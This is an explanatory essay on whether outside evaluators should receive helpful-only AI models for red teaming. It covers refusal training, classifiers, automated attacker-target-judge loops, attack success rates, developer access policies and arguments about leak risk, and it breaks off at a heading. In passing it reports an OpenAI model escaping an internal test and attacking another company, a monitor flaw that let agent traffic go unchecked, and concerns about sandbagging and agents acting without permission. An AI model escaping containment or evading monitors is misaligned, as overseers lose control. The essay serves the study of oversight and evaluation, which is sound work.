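# Should Evaluators Get Helpful-Only Models for Red Teaming?

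## What a helpful-only model is and why evaluators want one

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI language model that its developer has trained to answer any request, including those the public version would decline. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, both produce such versions for safety testing and do not offer them to the general public. Some outside evaluators also want to use them. These are researchers, firms and government institutes that test AI models without working for the developer. Much of their work is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone with bad intentions does. Whether vetted evaluators should get helpful-only models is disputed, because the models would also answer any request from someone who stole them.

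### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model learns to refuse late in its training. Developers first put a neural network through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says their training data included public internet pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage on almost any subject, but it makes a clumsy assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, warn that models without post-training, the next stage, are harder to use and generally do not show their full capabilities.

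Post-training turns the network into an assistant. The developer shows it examples of good answers and rewards it for answers that human or automated graders prefer, until it follows instructions and finishes tasks. Refusal training happens in the same stage. The developer collects requests it judges harmful and trains the model to decline them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a mechanism by which the model identifies a request as harmful and then declines to carry it out. OpenAI's recent models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, which helps them follow the company's policies, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). Helpful-only models exist because a developer can train a model to be helpful and leave out most or all of the refusal training.

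The developer then builds further defences around the finished model. The main one is the classifier, a separate AI filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. In Anthropic's products, a classifier can also send the request to an older model, which answers instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the same arrangement of trained refusals followed by classifiers, plus a third layer that detects and disrupts abuse after it happens.

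Developers have reasons to want both kinds of defence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rulebook for model behaviour, acknowledges that a model's own behaviour cannot deal with every risk. Mazeika and colleagues note that an output filter can also fail if the model is cooperating with the user, so the filter works best when the model also refuses harmful requests.

Classifiers are separate programs, so a developer can turn them off for one customer without changing the model. Refusals are in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, so removing them means training another version. Ahmad and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of giving testers models without safety measures. They note that such models are non-standard, may not exist by default, and need their own staff and computing.

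### Three things that people call "a model without safeguards"

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines helpful-only models as models that "answer any request, even if the request is harmful." OpenAI adds that post-training methods produce this behaviour, but the definition doesn't require a particular method. Anthropic uses the term a little more loosely. One passage of its system card describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, while another describes it as a variant with "reduced harmlessness training". A model with reduced harmlessness training may still refuse some requests, so evaluators who receive a helpful-only model should check how often it does.

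A safeguards-off model differs from a helpful-only model because the developer disables the classifiers but leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps any refusal training it had. A reader could easily mistake Anthropic's Mythos for a helpful-only model. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The system card for the earlier 5.1 pair describes Mythos in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none.

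A model can still refuse harmful requests when its extra production safeguards are off. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each, without those safeguards, and it refused 90.3% of the time. When Anthropic wanted a version that would go along with harmful tasks, it used a separate helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1. If a model that only has its safeguards off scores badly on a dangerous task, evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether it was unable to do the task or declined to try.

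Open-weight models can also be unlocked. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further, including to remove its refusals. When OpenAI released its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, its staff used adversarial fine-tuning (extra training aimed at the worst outcome) to estimate whether a malicious actor could bring the model to a high level of danger in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the method rather than repeat it, because runs on that scale need equipment and skills that few organisations outside the major AI companies have.

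An unlocked model may behave much like a helpful-only one, but the two differ in who controls them. A developer that lets an evaluator use a helpful-only model over the internet can log every request and cut off access at any time. Nobody can recall an unlocked model once thousands of people have copied the file.

| Version | Refusal training | Classifiers | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Present | On | Developer |
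| Safeguards-off model | Usually present | Off | Developer |
| Helpful-only model | Absent or much reduced | On or off, as the developer chooses | Developer |
| Unlocked open-weight model | Removed after release | None, unless the holder adds some | Whoever has a copy |

### One loop of automated red teaming

In much early red teaming, people tested models by hand, typing in one attempt after another. Mazeika and colleagues argue that hand testing cannot cover the range of situations a widely used model will meet. Automated red teaming uses one AI model to search for inputs that make another misbehave. The first model, the attacker, writes the attempts and the second, the target, responds to them. A judge, which can be a model or a simpler program, scores the responses.

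Suppose a publisher has trained its book-club chatbot never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. To test the rule, a tester tells an attacker model to get the chatbot to name the culprit in one particular book. The attacker first asks outright. The chatbot declines and offers to talk about the setting instead. The judge, which has been given the culprit's name, checks the reply for it and scores the attempt at zero.

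The attacker now receives the reply and the score and revises its question. On its second attempt, it asks which characters readers can look forward to meeting in the sequel. The chatbot lists everybody except the gardener, and the judge gives partial credit because the answer narrows the possibilities without naming the character. On its third attempt, the attacker asks why the gardener is missing, the chatbot explains, and the judge records a success. The publisher can use the transcript, which shows exactly how the chatbot broke the rule, to train it against this attack, and the tester moves on to the next novel.

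Developers run the same loop on serious subjects. OpenAI tests its models against attackers that probe them, respond to their answers and change strategy over several turns. It also uses a dedicated attacker model, GPT-Red, to generate adversarial prompts in bulk.

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the share of attempts that draw out the unwanted behaviour. If an attacker writes N attempts x₁ to x_N, the target f answers each, and the judge c returns 1 when the answer shows behaviour y and 0 when it does not, then

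ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y).

The formula is simple, but its results depend heavily on how the tester sets it up, including what the tester counts. Anthropic's system card includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that tries to plant hidden instructions in material a coding agent reads. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5, with the model's reasoning switched on and no extra protection. Only 0.3% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios. The per-attempt rate makes the model look almost fully secure, while the per-scenario rate is closer to what a patient attacker would experience. OpenAI uses the stricter count in its multi-turn tests, where the attacker gets n attempts and the target passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

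The judge is another source of error. Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on awkward cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then does what the attacker wanted, and many commonly used judges did poorly. They also found that, under the cruder scoring methods of earlier work, changing the length of answer the tester allows could by itself shift a success rate by up to 30%. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the set-ups match.

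### The two jobs

Any ordinary chat model could play the attacker in the book-club example, because nothing about detective novels triggers a refusal. If the subject were malware or a nerve agent instead, the attacker would have to write text that reads like a request for something harmful, or like the groundwork for one. This is close to what its own refusal training taught it to avoid, so it might refuse the task or make only a weak attempt. A helpful-only attacker doesn't have this problem. Researchers have measured how much the problem affects red teaming in practice.

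Anthropic itself uses a helpful-only model in this role. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, it ran about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model, effectively the attacker, probed the new model's behaviour. The investigator could play the user, write the new model's standing instructions, invent tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A separate judge scored each session on several dozen traits. Anthropic used two investigators, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and a helpful-only variant of it. It may have included the helpful-only variant because many of the scenarios involve attempted misuse, which an investigator that still refuses harmful requests might act out poorly.

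The target in this first job normally keeps its refusals, since they are part of what is being tested. A helpful-only target would comply at the first request, so testers would learn nothing about the public product's defences. Ahmad and colleagues say more generally that the goal of the test should determine which version testers receive.

The second job of a helpful-only model is to serve as the target. Evaluators want to know how much a model could help a criminal if its refusals failed, and they can't find out if the model refuses. For two releases, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of subject-matter experts to devise biological scenarios and work through them with a helpful-only model. The experts scored how much its guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to check its own claims about how much the model could help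 a motivated beginner, and it needed people who could tell sound laboratory advice from advice that was merely fluent.

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns also uses helpful-only models, but without human experts. The model is told to run a deceptive campaign over several weeks on simulated social media platforms, for instance to depress turnout for a candidate, while the simulation bans its accounts and limits how fast it can post. The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 reached median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two scenarios, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5. The fully trained versions refused to take part, so Anthropic could not have seen this increase without helpful-only variants. Anthropic still judged the test inconclusive about whether the model had crossed its danger threshold, because the scores were close to the test's maximum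 and the audience consisted of simulated users.

The term "red teaming" does not always cover both of these jobs. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in 2024, counted expert assessment of a model's scientific abilities as part of external red teaming. A year later, OpenAI reserved the term for stress tests of specific safeguards and gave expert assessment a separate name. An offer of access "for red teaming" may therefore cover both jobs or only safeguard testing.

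The jobs also carry different risks. An attacker ordinarily produces prompts. A leaked prompt that works can do damage because it gets past the safeguards on a product that many people use, but the developer can fix the vulnerability, and the prompt then loses its value. A target under test produces the dangerous material itself, such as laboratory advice or a working exploit, and if it has tools and a network connection, it can also take dangerous actions. The developer has no comparable fix for a leaked laboratory protocol.

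An evaluator may be able to substitute another model for the attacker, but not for the target. Any sufficiently capable model that won't refuse the task might serve as the attacker, including one the evaluator already has, whereas the target has to be the model being tested. A developer can also restrict an attacker more easily. For work on fraud, it could provide a helpful-only attacker and leave the biology classifiers running without much effect on the work, but those classifiers would ruin a test of what the model knows about biology. There may therefore be a good case for providing a helpful-only model for one use but not the other.

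## Who gets these models today, and on what terms

OpenAI and Anthropic mention only a few outside users of helpful-only models: OpenAI's panel of biology experts, some of the assessors OpenAI hires, and two government institutes that work with Anthropic. The uses they describe all involve testing the model itself or using it as a baseline for scoring other tests. Neither company's account of this access mentions lending outsiders a helpful-only model to use as an attacker, so that use has no clear precedent, although it seems to carry less risk.

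### OpenAI's default and its contracts

OpenAI published its policy on access for outside assessors in November 2025. By default, OpenAI gives them models that it intends to release or that are ready for release. It provides deeper access, such as helpful-only models, when an evaluation needs it. The policy has no criteria for when an evaluation needs a helpful-only model, so OpenAI decides.

OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints of GPT-5 (copies saved partway through development) and some of its own test results. Groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested models with and without safety mitigations. Several others could read the model's raw chain of thought, which helps them notice if a model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI calls the less protected versions "models with fewer mitigations", which could mean helpful-only models, safeguards-off models or both.

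Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidential information and factual errors. OpenAI offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. Assessors may use their work in noncommercial research and academic publications if they first get OpenAI's written approval and disclose nothing confidential. Confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs and any work the assessor produced with them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released that version to the general public by the proposed publication date.

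Under this definition, a model tested before launch stops being non-public once OpenAI releases it, and one of the excerpts then lifts the duty of confidentiality from noncommercial research on it. OpenAI doesn't release the helpful-only version, so what an assessor learns from it stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise in writing. The same excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model will probably be obsolete by then.

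An assessor who finds dangerous knowledge behind a product's refusals may therefore need OpenAI's permission to tell the public. OpenAI has approved reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; and the security firm Irregular.

In September 2026, OpenAI set out four areas that it wants outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is that the company should have time to fix findings before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a working attack on a product's safeguards, but it is harder to justify for a finding about what a model knows, which a developer can't patch in the same way.

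### What Anthropic gives government testers

The most detailed public account of helpful-only access concerns two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave them versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences.

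The helpful-only variants, by contrast, let testers score harmful outputs precisely and benchmark the model's capabilities, according to Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't describe the scoring, but a helpful-only answer is a natural reference point. An attack can get past a refusal and still produce a vague or garbled answer. Comparing that answer with the helpful-only model's would show how much of the model's capability the attacker had reached.

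Anthropic also gave the institutes details of how its safeguards work, a record of known vulnerabilities, and its content policies, including the specific requests it prohibits. The institutes could see the scores its classifiers assigned, so they knew whether a failed attack had come close. At critical times, the two sides were in contact every day.

Anthropic says this access led to more sophisticated discoveries, including an attack that made it restructure its safeguards. But it does not compare these results with those of testers who lacked the access, and the institutes received so many things at once that nobody can tell how much the helpful-only models contributed.

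OpenAI works with the same two institutes and says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* that it was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with them. These agreements don't guarantee that testers see the finished product. Before GPT-5.5 was released, AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its other outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

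### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, developers began to let some evaluators work inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes arrangements that give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. GovAI's researchers argue that such assessments can go deeper while keeping access under stronger security controls, and they recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

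In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, not whether outsiders could misuse the models.

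The companies had no right to approve METR's final report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. They could still redact their own non-public information, and they could leave the project without any announcement until they had approved any of it for publication. METR says that because it needed good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main conclusions.

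That autumn, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

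The six-member METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian-language report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

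These general terms probably give METR access to helpful-only models, though that is an inference. Anthropic's own staff use them in risk tests, including one in which a helpful-only version of Opus 5 fell well short of running an influence campaign by itself. If METR has the same tools, it may be able to run similar tests. But METR has mainly been interested in what models do of their own accord, rather than what they would do for a criminal.

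OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The programme that followed is narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its description of their tasks:

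- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations also intend to arrange a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
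- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Apollo plans to send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

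Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the clearest list of terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read their raw chains of thought. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and pays for computing, but Transluce accepts no fee. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and it will report what OpenAI granted and refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

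Transluce's list does not include helpful-only models. Transluce could ask for one, but the agreement bars it from publishing results on internal-only models, and a helpful-only version would presumably count as internal-only. Transluce might then be able to share its findings only with the committee. The other three assignments also concern alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, so they offer little reason to ask for a model that complies with criminals' requests.

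Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo had also complained by December 4. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, says in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training."

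### Fewer safeguards for verified users

Some people who are neither developers nor evaluators can use less protected models. For example, approved organisations can use Anthropic's Mythos, which has fewer filters than the public Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together in June 2026 and has kept this division in later releases.

A programme like this serves people whose ordinary work a classifier would flag as dangerous. A hospital's security team, for instance, may need to know how an attack on its own network would work. The developer checks who the user is and relaxes the filters, but the model still refuses most plainly malicious requests, as the tests of Mythos 5.1 showed. An evaluator with a verified account would therefore be interrupted less often when testing technical skills, but some of the model's apparent failures could still be unstated refusals.

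Verified-user programmes show that a developer is willing to vet outsiders and switch off some protections for them. They also give red teamers a practical alternative to helpful-only models. If classifiers are the main obstacle to using a model as an attacker, Mythos may be good enough. A verified account will help much less if the main obstacle is the model's refusal training.

### What the EU Code and the AEF-1 standard ask for

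Besides companies' own policies, there is now the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the EU's AI law. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". The Code doesn't say what any of these would look like in practice, so Charnock and colleagues try to fill in the details.

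Measure 3.5 comes closest to requiring helpful-only access. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires signatories to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with their chains of thought. If a developer has a helpful-only version, that would be the obvious one to share. However, the measure applies to monitoring after a model has gone on the market, and finding a dangerous capability is most valuable before release.

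Charnock and colleagues argue that signatories probably have to provide similar access for full risk assessments too, because the security risks and costs of sharing such a version are about the same before and after release. This reading is plausible but not settled, and they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement about which access is appropriate. A developer could answer that the risks are greater before release, when its defences are unfinished and a leak would reveal an unannounced product.

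The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. In 2025, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A helpful-only model would have saved them the effort of getting around refusals, but they would still have had little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

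AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated." Under that wording, whether evaluators need a helpful-only model depends on what they are measuring. They don't need one to test whether the public product refuses properly, but they probably do to measure the underlying model's knowledge of pathogens. The standard also recommends that evaluators receive relevant information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues complain that neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies when each method of access is necessary.

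AEF-1 can be useful even when a developer refuses a request. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so readers can see which of Transluce's conclusions rest on limited access.

### Three levels of access

To make such comparisons easier, Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, based mainly on how far an evaluator can see inside the model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its activations, the signals that pass through the network as it works.

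| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release, helpful-only versions, checkpoints, chains of thought, and a switch for the classifiers | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, and the classifiers' responses | All of AL1, plus tool settings and a detailed account of how internal tests work | At least 20 business days |
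| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus full access to activations and classifiers, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator chooses | All of AL2, plus full internal reports, a detailed breakdown of training data, and rules for staff access | More than 20 business days |

Helpful-only models belong to AL1, the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk, and regard it as the minimum under the EU Code. They would therefore make helpful-only access routine, while OpenAI's policy makes it an exception that an evaluation has to justify.

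Helpful-only access is placed low because the levels measure how much an evaluator can learn about or take from the model. Someone who can only send it questions learns little about its architecture and can't copy its weights, so the developer's trade secrets are fairly safe. The answers may still be dangerous, since a helpful-only model will answer requests that every other safeguard exists to stop. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to help with a cyberattack, but they treat this as an extreme case. A scale based on the harm that outputs could do might put a helpful-only model well above access to word probabilities.

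AL2 complicates this further because an evaluator who can fine-tune a model on any data can train away its refusals, as people do with open-weight models. A developer that allowed unrestricted fine-tuning but withheld its helpful-only version would therefore gain little security, and the evaluator would have to spend time making an inferior copy.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 now, because technical and legal safeguards can deal with most of the remaining risk. They based the levels on what companies had made public by January 2026, and reported that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. Practice has since changed. Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI, which involves analysing model internals, appears to come close to that kind of access.

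### Researchers with no agreement

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer, so they have to wait for the public release and test the same product as everyone else, with its refusals, classifiers and limits on how many requests they can send. Charnock and colleagues point out that such testing can't reliably measure a model's capabilities, because the safeguards hide them, and that it comes too late to find dangers before release.

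In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test their products in good faith. Companies' terms of service discouraged this research, because a tester trying to provoke harmful answers can look like a customer who wants them. The proposal would have protected independent researchers who attacked the public model, but it would not have given them access to a version with fewer safeguards.

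Anthropic and OpenAI select the organisations that take part in their newer programmes, so these do little to help a university student or a small laboratory without contacts. They can still download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. The modified model may be usable for attacking other models, but testing it can't show what information a closed model has learned.

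## Three positions on access and the reasons for each

Developers have decided access case by case, and few people have argued for a general rule about helpful-only models. But three positions appear in what developers, evaluators and researchers have written about outside testing. Some would give the models to any evaluator who passes a proper check. Others would limit them to the developer, or to the developer and a few government institutes. A compromise would let vetted outsiders use them for one task at a time, under supervision. All sides accept that someone should test what a model can do without its refusals, but they disagree about who should do it and on whose computers.

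### Broad access for vetted evaluators

The argument for broad access has four premises:

1. Criminals and hostile states can work without refusals, either by getting round them or by using models that have none.
2. A test that stops at a model's refusals therefore understates what such an attacker could do.
3. Outside testers find dangers that a developer's own staff miss.
4. Missing a danger costs more than giving a careful evaluator access.

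Therefore, evaluators who pass a check on their competence and security should get helpful-only models.

Charnock and colleagues come closest to this position. They put helpful-only models in their lowest level of access and write that evaluators can look for dangerous capabilities at that level "whilst maintaining strong security guarantees". Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain the second premise in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Many evaluations are meant to measure the most a model can do, and for these "it is useful for evaluators to have access to a 'helpful-only' version". They add that an evaluator who has the model both with and without its safeguards can compare the two to measure directly how well the safeguards work.

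These arguments concern the model as a target. Neither group asks developers to lend outsiders a helpful-only model to use as an attacker, so the argument for that half of the position has to be made by analogy. If criminals can write their attacks with a model that never refuses, testers whose attacker model does refuse may never try some of the attacks that criminals will use. The analogy is weaker than the original argument because testers may be able to use another attacker model.

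Some evidence supports the first premise. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes WormGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared in 2023. Its creator claimed to have made it by further training a small open-weight model on material about malware. The paper also cites a criminal who used Anthropic's product, with its safeguards in place, to automate break-ins that may have affected 17 or more organisations. These cases show that some attackers get past refusals or avoid them. Refusals still have some use, since an attacker who has to work around them loses time and may get a worse answer. A helpful-only model therefore gives an upper limit on what attackers could obtain. Supporters of broad access can reply that a developer needs to know this limit before release, because the developer can't predict how good next year's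 attacks will be.

The best evidence that outsiders find what insiders miss comes from METR's first assessment inside Anthropic, in March 2026. According to GovAI, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. However, by this account, METR found it through knowledge gained by working inside the company's systems rather than through a helpful-only model.

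Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that began earlier in development. It asks for "employee-equivalent access", which would let evaluators see more of a company, but it also leaves unclear whether that includes helpful-only models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) suggests that even helpful-only access is too little. It concludes from earlier studies that tests based only on a model's outputs miss risks, and an evaluator who sends questions to a helpful-only model still sees only outputs.

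Developers accept the third premise themselves. OpenAI writes that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". The main dispute is therefore over the fourth premise, which compares two costs. Let p be the chance that access reveals a danger that everyone would otherwise have missed, and D the harm that the developer prevents by acting on the discovery. Let q be the chance that access leads to a leak or misuse, and L the harm that follows. Leaving aside the cost of running the programme, access is worth giving when

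pD > qL.

Supporters of broad access think D is very large because a released model reaches the whole public. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI rated it the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. Transformer reports that OpenAI relied on its safeguards to keep the most dangerous of these abilities from ordinary users, while vetted users could request more access. If safeguards like these fail, anyone who can use the product may be able to use the abilities they block. Supporters also think q is small. Charnock and colleagues, for example, consider leaks by evaluators unlikely.

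But nobody has measured p or q, and D and L tend to rise together. A model that could really help someone build a weapon most needs testing, but would also do the most damage in the wrong hands, so greater capability doesn't settle the argument. Access also becomes less valuable with each new evaluator, since the tenth will mostly find what the first nine found.

### Keeping the models with developers and governments

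Nobody seems to argue that private evaluators should never have a helpful-only model. OpenAI's policy leans toward that position because it makes such access an exception and requires "strict security measures" for it. Governments have had generous access. For example, CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave AISI "test models stripped of any guardrails", along with prototypes of its safeguards and access to its internal monitoring models. AISI used them to test protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

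OpenAI has made exceptions for private groups too. Besides its panel of biology experts, GovAI's researchers list METR and SecureBio among the evaluators that have tested "helpful-only or rail-free" versions, in both cases of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A case for keeping the models in fewer hands therefore has to be assembled from worries that people have raised about outside access in general:

1. A helpful-only model will help anyone who can reach it, so one stolen password or one dishonest tester is enough to cause serious harm.
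2. The developer can cut off access afterwards, but it can't take back what someone has already copied.
3. Every additional holder adds another chance of this happening.
4. The developer already has the model and can run the tests itself, with government institutes as an independent check.

Therefore, nobody else should have it.

The dishonest tester is the malicious evaluator that Charnock and colleagues describe. A defender of custody can accept that such people are rare and still argue that a small chance of a large enough harm is too much. Bucknall and colleagues write that developers want to "reduce potential downstream harm and related reputational risks". The concern for reputation complicates the argument, because a company also has a commercial interest in keeping embarrassing outputs private, and an outsider whose request it refuses can't tell which motive led to the refusal.

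Hurel and colleagues cite the best-known leak. In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA, then its newest language model, to approved outside researchers, but the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Those researchers had been given the weights, whereas an evaluator who uses a helpful-only model over the internet has no model file to leak. The LLaMA case is therefore a strong argument against handing over weights, but a much weaker one against giving evaluators access to a model on the developer's servers.

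With remote access, the login can leak. GovAI's researchers point out that stolen credentials are among the most common ways into an organisation and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. Hurel and colleagues give an example from August 2025, when Google reported that attackers had stolen the access tokens of a chatbot made by the software firm Salesloft. Companies had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce accounts, and the attackers used the tokens to take large amounts of customer data. A thief could reach a helpful-only model by the same route, through a trusted partner with weaker security than the company it works with, though these attackers weren't after an AI model.

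The third premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of a serious leak each year. The yearly chance of at least one leak among n holders is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten holders and 40% for fifty. The 1% is invented, and real evaluators would differ greatly, but because the overall risk grows with the number of holders, vetting each evaluator carefully may not be enough if there are many of them.

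The same reasoning applies inside the developer. Several employees may already be able to use the model, so a handful of vetted outsiders might add little to the risk. GovAI's researchers similarly argue that, with strict enough rules, an outside evaluator could be less likely to take trade secrets to a competitor than an employee, who may be free to join one.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how a developer could run dangerous tests itself and still involve outsiders. The outside reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. But reviewers in this arrangement judge only the tests the developer chose to run and the evidence it chose to share.

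A large developer can also afford security that most evaluators can't. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes offline environments for training and testing models. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack these environments, and the models found new paths to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines. Few outside organisations could check their own defences like this. But OpenAI made these improvements after its models had broken out of an internal test in July and attacked another company, so the safety of keeping a model with its developer depends on how well the developer can contain it.

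Adding governments to the arrangement answers part of this objection. An institute such as AISI can draw on government experts and may have national security test questions that it can't show to a private company. But its capacity is limited. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US government redirected its own institute towards national security in 2025, including work on foreign AI systems. If only these two institutes could use helpful-only models, outside testing would depend on their budgets and political instructions. Hurel and colleagues also quote a warning that overly strict access rules could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

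### Access for one task at a time

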